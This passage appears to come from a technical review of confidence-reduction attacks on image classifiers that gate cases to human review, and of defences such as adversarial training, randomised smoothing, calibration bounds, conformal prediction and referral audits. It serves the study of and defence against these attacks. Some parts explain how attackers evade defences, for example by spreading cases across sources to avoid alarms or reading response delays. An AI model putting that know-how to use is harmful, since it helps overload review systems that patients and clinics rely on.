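Another method fits a smooth curve (a spline) to the scores. It did even worse on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.681 under attack, but kept the ECE to 0.104 on Caltech-101. The network is right 97% of the time on Caltech-101, so even its low-scoring predictions are probably mostly right, and a curve fitted to clean data would raise their scores.

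Compression scaling deliberately raises low confidence scores by splitting the confidence range into bins and moving each bin to a higher, narrower range. Obadinma and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a good classifier is often both accurate and confident, so attacks usually do the most harm by lowering its scores. For example, if scores from 0 to 0.5 are moved to the range 0.8 to 0.9, and scores from 0.5 to 1 to the range 0.9 to 1, an attacked image that scored 0.48 now scores 0.896. A blurred image whose low score of 0.48 was justified is also raised to 0.896.

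For a gate, this is the same as lowering the threshold. A gate set at 0.90 now accepts everything that used to score above 0.50. The AURC doesn't change because the order of the scores stays the same.

The ECE doesn't show this problem. Suppose a mixed attack on a classifier with 88% accuracy leaves every correct prediction at 0.5 confidence and every wrong one at 1. Compression moves the correct ones to 0.9, which gives an ECE of 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.208, close to the measured 0.218, but every mistake still has higher confidence than every correct prediction. Compression would also make a weak classifier badly overconfident without any attack, since one that is right 60% of the time would never report confidence below 80%.

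AAA (Adversarial Attack Against Attackers) slightly alters the reported scores so that an attacker who follows them searches in the wrong direction. It did about as well as compression scaling on CIFAR-100 and better on road signs. It can mislead only attackers who rely on the reported scores, because an attacker with a copy of the network can compute gradients from the unaltered logits.

### Adversarial training

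Adversarial training makes the network itself harder to attack. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change to each example that increases the loss most, and the network learns to give the changed example its original label. This should also limit confidence reduction. With two classes, an attacker who cannot reach the decision boundary cannot lower confidence to 50%.

An attacker who can't change the label may still lower confidence enough to cause problems. In the linear example, a budget of 0.03 left the label unchanged but reduced confidence to 73%, which would be below most acceptance thresholds.

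The benefit of adversarial training varied widely in tests by Obadinma and colleagues. For ResNet-50, it cut ECE under attack from 0.397 to 0.079 on Caltech-101, but only from 0.606 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100, where it also lowered accuracy by nine points. For ViT on CIFAR-100, it cut ECE from 0.616 to 0.519 and lowered accuracy by about five points. Training on the researchers' own label-preserving attacks reduced accuracy less but gave less protection.

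*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* is more optimistic. It covers 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by how well they resist attacks on their labels. For each image, the study measures the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$\text{span}(x)=\max_{\delta}H(x+\delta)-\min_{\delta}H(x+\delta)$$

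$H$ is the entropy of the output, which runs from 0 when one class has all the probability to $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. A small span means the attacker can't move the uncertainty far in either direction.

The paper's labels for the two attacks conflict. In one equation, the change that maximises uncertainty is labelled an overconfidence attack and marked with a down arrow, but in the next sentence it is labelled an underconfidence attack. The loss functions and results make sense only if the underconfidence attack raises entropy.

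With a budget of 8 brightness levels, 14 CIFAR-10 models had average spans between 0.335 and 0.920, or 15% to 40% of the maximum of 2.30. A fifteenth had a span of only 0.149, but the study marks this as unreliable because the model's design can hide useful gradients from the attack. With 4 levels, the eight ImageNet models had average spans between 1.35 and 2.27, or 20% to 33% of the maximum of 6.91.

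The study did not measure the span of any undefended model, so these figures can't show how much adversarial training reduced it. The claim that it does so rests partly on a theoretical argument for two classes. Suppose the true probability of class A for some input is $z$. Given enough data, ordinary training leads the network to report $z$. If an attacker can move the reported probability by up to $\beta$, adversarial training leads it to report

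$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

For $z$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.2, this is 0.74. A network trained this way is underconfident even on clean inputs. The study argues that this helps against overconfidence attacks, because the attacker has to raise confidence by more. However, it makes confidence reduction attacks easier. A gate set at 80% would reject this input without any attack, and with a gate set at 70%, the attacker would have to remove only four percentage points of confidence instead of 20.

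### Is a narrow span real protection?

The models with the narrowest spans tended to be the least confident on clean images. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models under their RobustBench names. The middle columns give accuracy minus confidence, so a positive number means underconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, clean | Gap, underconfidence attack | Average span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli2022 | 85.7% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.335 |
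| Peng2023 | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.368 |
| Gowal2021 (larger version) | 88.7% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.555 |
| Engstrom2019 | 87.0% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.821 |
| Xu2023 | 93.7% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.920 |

Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the span has a rank correlation of −0.84 with the clean gap but only −0.44 with accuracy under label-changing attacks. So a model's initial underconfidence predicts its span better than its accuracy under those attacks does. On ImageNet the two correlations are about equal, at −0.57 and −0.55, but with only eight models neither is very informative.

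Addepalli2022 has an average confidence of about 47% on clean images, so a gate set at 90% confidence could accept at most 46% of them.

Low confidence can narrow the span without making a model harder to attack. In the linear example, an attack with a budget of 0.03 lowered the margin from 4 to 1 and confidence from 98% to 73%, which raised the entropy by 0.49. With the margin divided by 10, the same attack lowers confidence from 60% to 52% and raises the entropy by only 0.02. The label still flips at the same budget, and the attack still lowers the margin by three-quarters. An operator of this model would have to set a much lower confidence threshold, and the attack would cross it just as easily.

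Some evidence suggests that the RobustBench models do more than shrink their scores. The study tested whether six of them could use uncertainty to tell ordinary CIFAR-10 images from images of unfamiliar classes. This test depends on the order of the scores. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 on clean images. When an attacker lowered the uncertainty of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models and to 0.35 for the sixth. Ledda and colleagues had earlier made an undefended model more certain about unfamiliar images than about any ordinary one. Both are overconfidence attacks, however, and the RobustBench study has no matching test of order for confidence reduction.

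The two studies disagree more about what counts as a good result than about the measurements. Obadinma and colleagues also tested RobustBench models on CIFAR-100 and found that their calibration changed little under attack. For one model with 62% accuracy, the mixed attack raised the ECE only from 0.190 to 0.209. But Obadinma and colleagues consider such models unsuitable where calibration matters, because the calibration error is already high on clean images.

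### Training on other kinds of attack

Cheng and colleagues used inverse adversarial training, in which a small ResNet trains on images from their own underconfidence attack and learns to give them their true label with more confidence. On CIFAR-10, this network resisted the attack better than networks trained in other ways. Combining the method with ordinary adversarial training gave similar protection against the underconfidence attack, with better results at attack budgets below 0.08. The combination also resisted label-changing attacks about as well as ordinary adversarial training alone.

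Two existing methods that train a network to lower its confidence on attacked images made it more sensitive to the underconfidence attack. The methods help against attacks that cause wrong labels, since a gate can reject wrong predictions made with low confidence. But they also teach the network to become less confident when it detects a suspicious change, which is what a confidence reduction attacker wants.

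Cheng and colleagues tested their network against the same kind of attack they had trained it on. Obadinma and colleagues had less success with a similar idea, but they trained their network on gradient-based attacks and tested it with random search, a different kind of attack.

Training a network on one kind of attack can leave it worse off than having no defence. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tested Bayesian networks, which average over many possible settings of their parameters, on handwritten digits. Its entropy attack is designed to make the output as uncertain as possible, whether or not the label changes. The paper scored the networks by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the right digit has a higher probability.

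| Training | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Negative log-likelihood, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% → 89% | 0.12 → 0.41 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% → 79% | 2.82 → 3.24 |
| A random mixture of attacks | 97% → 94% | 0.22 → 0.43 |

Most of the difference existed before the attack. A network that gave every digit a 10% chance would score 2.30, so a score of 2.82 on clean digits means the adversarially trained network sometimes gave the right digit almost no chance. Underconfidence therefore can't have been its main problem, contrary to what the two-class theory would suggest. The mixture of attacks kept both accuracy and probabilities much closer to their clean values, although digits are an easy test.

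*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Ordinary label-changing attacks often made the model more confident, the opposite of what a confidence reduction attack does. The paper's training method makes the scores for an attacked image resemble those for the clean one, in both overall strength and balance between classes.

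With a budget of one brightness level, training to match the clean scores raised average accuracy under PGD from less than 4% to 32.2% across 16 datasets, but lowered clean accuracy from 64.5% to 54.2%. Training only for the right label would have lowered clean accuracy to 43.8%. Matching the clean scores should in principle also help against confidence reduction, but Lu and colleagues tested only attacks meant to cause errors.

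### Guarantees for a single score

All these results depend on which attack the researchers tried. A certificate instead limits what any attack of a given size can do. The most common way to get one is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of the input and combines the classifier's outputs. A small change to the input barely changes the overall mix of noisy copies, so the combined output can't change much.

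If the system averages the probability of a class over the noisy copies, the result $p$ has a guaranteed minimum. For any change with an L2 norm of at most $R$,

$$p(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and an average confidence of 95%, the guarantees are:

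| Largest change $R$ | Lowest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 36% |

Smoothing lets an operator identify predictions that no attacker within the perturbation limit $R$ can push below a confidence threshold. At $R$ = 0.1, an attacker can't push a smoothed score below 90% if it starts at 95.4% or higher.

These limits are small compared with the attacks. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.005, ACE's middle budget, gives an L2 norm of 1.94. The guarantee for a change that large is practically zero with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and only 38% with $\sigma$ = 1, which is enough noise to ruin most images. Smoothing is also slow because the classifier must process many noisy copies of each input, often thousands for a reliable certificate.

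In 2020, Kumar and colleagues published a method that uses smoothing to certify a classifier's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues applied it to images from their attacks and found that the certified minimum confidence was about the same as for the original images, although the smoothed classifier's accuracy changed. They concluded that better defences were still needed, because these methods are slow and reduce accuracy.

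### Guarantees for calibration

A certificate for one score doesn't directly limit the calibration error over many predictions. In 2023, Emde and colleagues extended the approach to bound the worst calibration error an attacker could cause.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error within each confidence bin without smoothing or retraining. The bound is the sum of three terms: the bin's error on clean images, an allowance for the limited number of examples, and the most an attack might move the confidence. The last term is the steepest gradient of confidence among the bin's examples, multiplied by the size of the change to the image. With a clean error of 0.03, 200 examples, a steepest gradient of 1.5 and a change of 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.15 = 0.276.

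They tested it on 11 medical image tasks with an L2 limit of 0.1. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that limit allows a change of about a fifteenth of a brightness level to every value, or a full level to 650 values. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. On the other three it held less often, and in only 23% of bins for a small ResNet under PGD.

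The bound was also loose. For the two smaller ViTs on the eight similar tasks, it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. A hospital that knew only that its classifier's calibration error was at most 0.4 would have little reason to trust the confidence scores.

It is also not a strict guarantee, because the gradient only describes the classifier's behaviour very close to each image. In the linear example, the gradient at 98% confidence predicts a 5-point fall in confidence for a budget of 0.03, but the actual fall is 25 points because softmax gets steeper as confidence drops. Using the steepest gradient in the bin reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

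The tests used random noise and attacks designed to change labels, but the reasoning suits confidence reduction better. The allowance for a limited number of examples doesn't account for an attacker who makes correct predictions wrong. An attack that leaves the labels unchanged doesn't affect accuracy, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Sets of possible labels

A system can also report a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence score. In conformal prediction, an operator uses labelled examples to choose a probability cutoff, and the system reports every label above it. The operator can set the cutoff so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time, for example. This only works if new inputs resemble the labelled examples, and an attack changes the inputs so that they don't.

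Suppose the cutoff for the road-sign classifier is 0.12. On the clean image, only "stop" is above it, at 0.844. After the attack, "stop" has 0.545 and "yield" has 0.365, so the set contains both. The set still includes the right label but is less useful, and a system that refers every set with more than one label to a person would refer this one. If the attacker instead spread the probability evenly over 100 classes, every label would fall below the cutoff and the set would be empty.

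Robust conformal prediction lowers the cutoff by the most that an attack could lower a label's probability, a limit that can be calculated with a method such as randomised smoothing. If no attack could lower a probability by more than 0.05, the cutoff would become 0.07. The set would then still contain the right label at the guaranteed rate, but the set for the clean stop sign would contain both "stop" and "yield", because "yield" has a probability of 0.114. If an attack could lower a probability by 0.30, as in the road-sign example, the system would have to report every label every time.

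Robust conformal prediction protects against leaving the right label out of the prediction set, which is rarely the aim of a confidence reduction attack. It doesn't prevent needless referrals and may cause more of them on clean inputs.

### Limits, tracking and audits

Operators can reduce the harm without changing the classifier, for example by limiting how many cases each user can send to human review, as in the GateDrain simulation. In the earlier example, reviewers had room for 200 extra cases a day. If each account could send at most five cases a day, an attacker would need 41 accounts to create a backlog. But an honest clinic with many difficult cases might also reach the limit, and its remaining cases would have to wait or go without review.

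Tracking referrals by source helps when an attacker uses only a few sources. Suppose 100 sources each submit 100 cases a day, and the gate normally refers 5% of them. Forty extra referrals are hard to notice in a daily total of about 500. If they all come from one source, its referrals rise from about 5 to 45. An alarm at 12 referrals would catch this, with about three false alarms a week across all the sources. An attacker who spread the 40 cases evenly would add less than one to each source and avoid the alarm.

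Audits of referred cases can catch an attack spread over many sources. Suppose the classifier is normally right on 80% of the 500 cases it refers. If an attack adds 380 correctly classified cases, its accuracy on referred cases rises to 89%. That rise is only about twice the standard deviation for a random sample of 100 referred cases, but more than four times for a sample of 400. Reviewers should label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, which might influence them. If the model's owner might be lowering the scores, someone outside the organisation has to run the check, as in *Confidential Guardian*.

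These calculations show what the measures could do under simple assumptions, not how well they work in practice. Apart from the GateDrain simulation, the evidence for the measures is indirect.

### Hiding the scores

An operator can return only the predicted label, without a confidence score. This would stop the random-search attack of Obadinma and colleagues, but not the black-box version of Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE attack, which needs only labels from the target. Galil and El-Yaniv also consider whether a lender could defend itself by monitoring accuracy or paying for an AI firewall service. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal ACE, because the attack leaves accuracy unchanged. They argue that a firewall would find ACE harder to detect than an ordinary attack because it makes smaller changes to the input.

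The extra checks an operator might add may also depend on secrecy. Kalita and Singh warn that input detectors often fail once the attacker knows about them, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that an independent verifier works only while the attacker can't reach it.

Even without scores, an attacker may be able to tell from the delay whether a case went to review, as with the cloud model in GateDrain. An operator could return every answer after the same delay, but everyone would then wait as long as the slowest cases. Hiding the scores also takes them away from doctors and others who use them to make decisions, so hiding them makes more sense when only the gate uses them.
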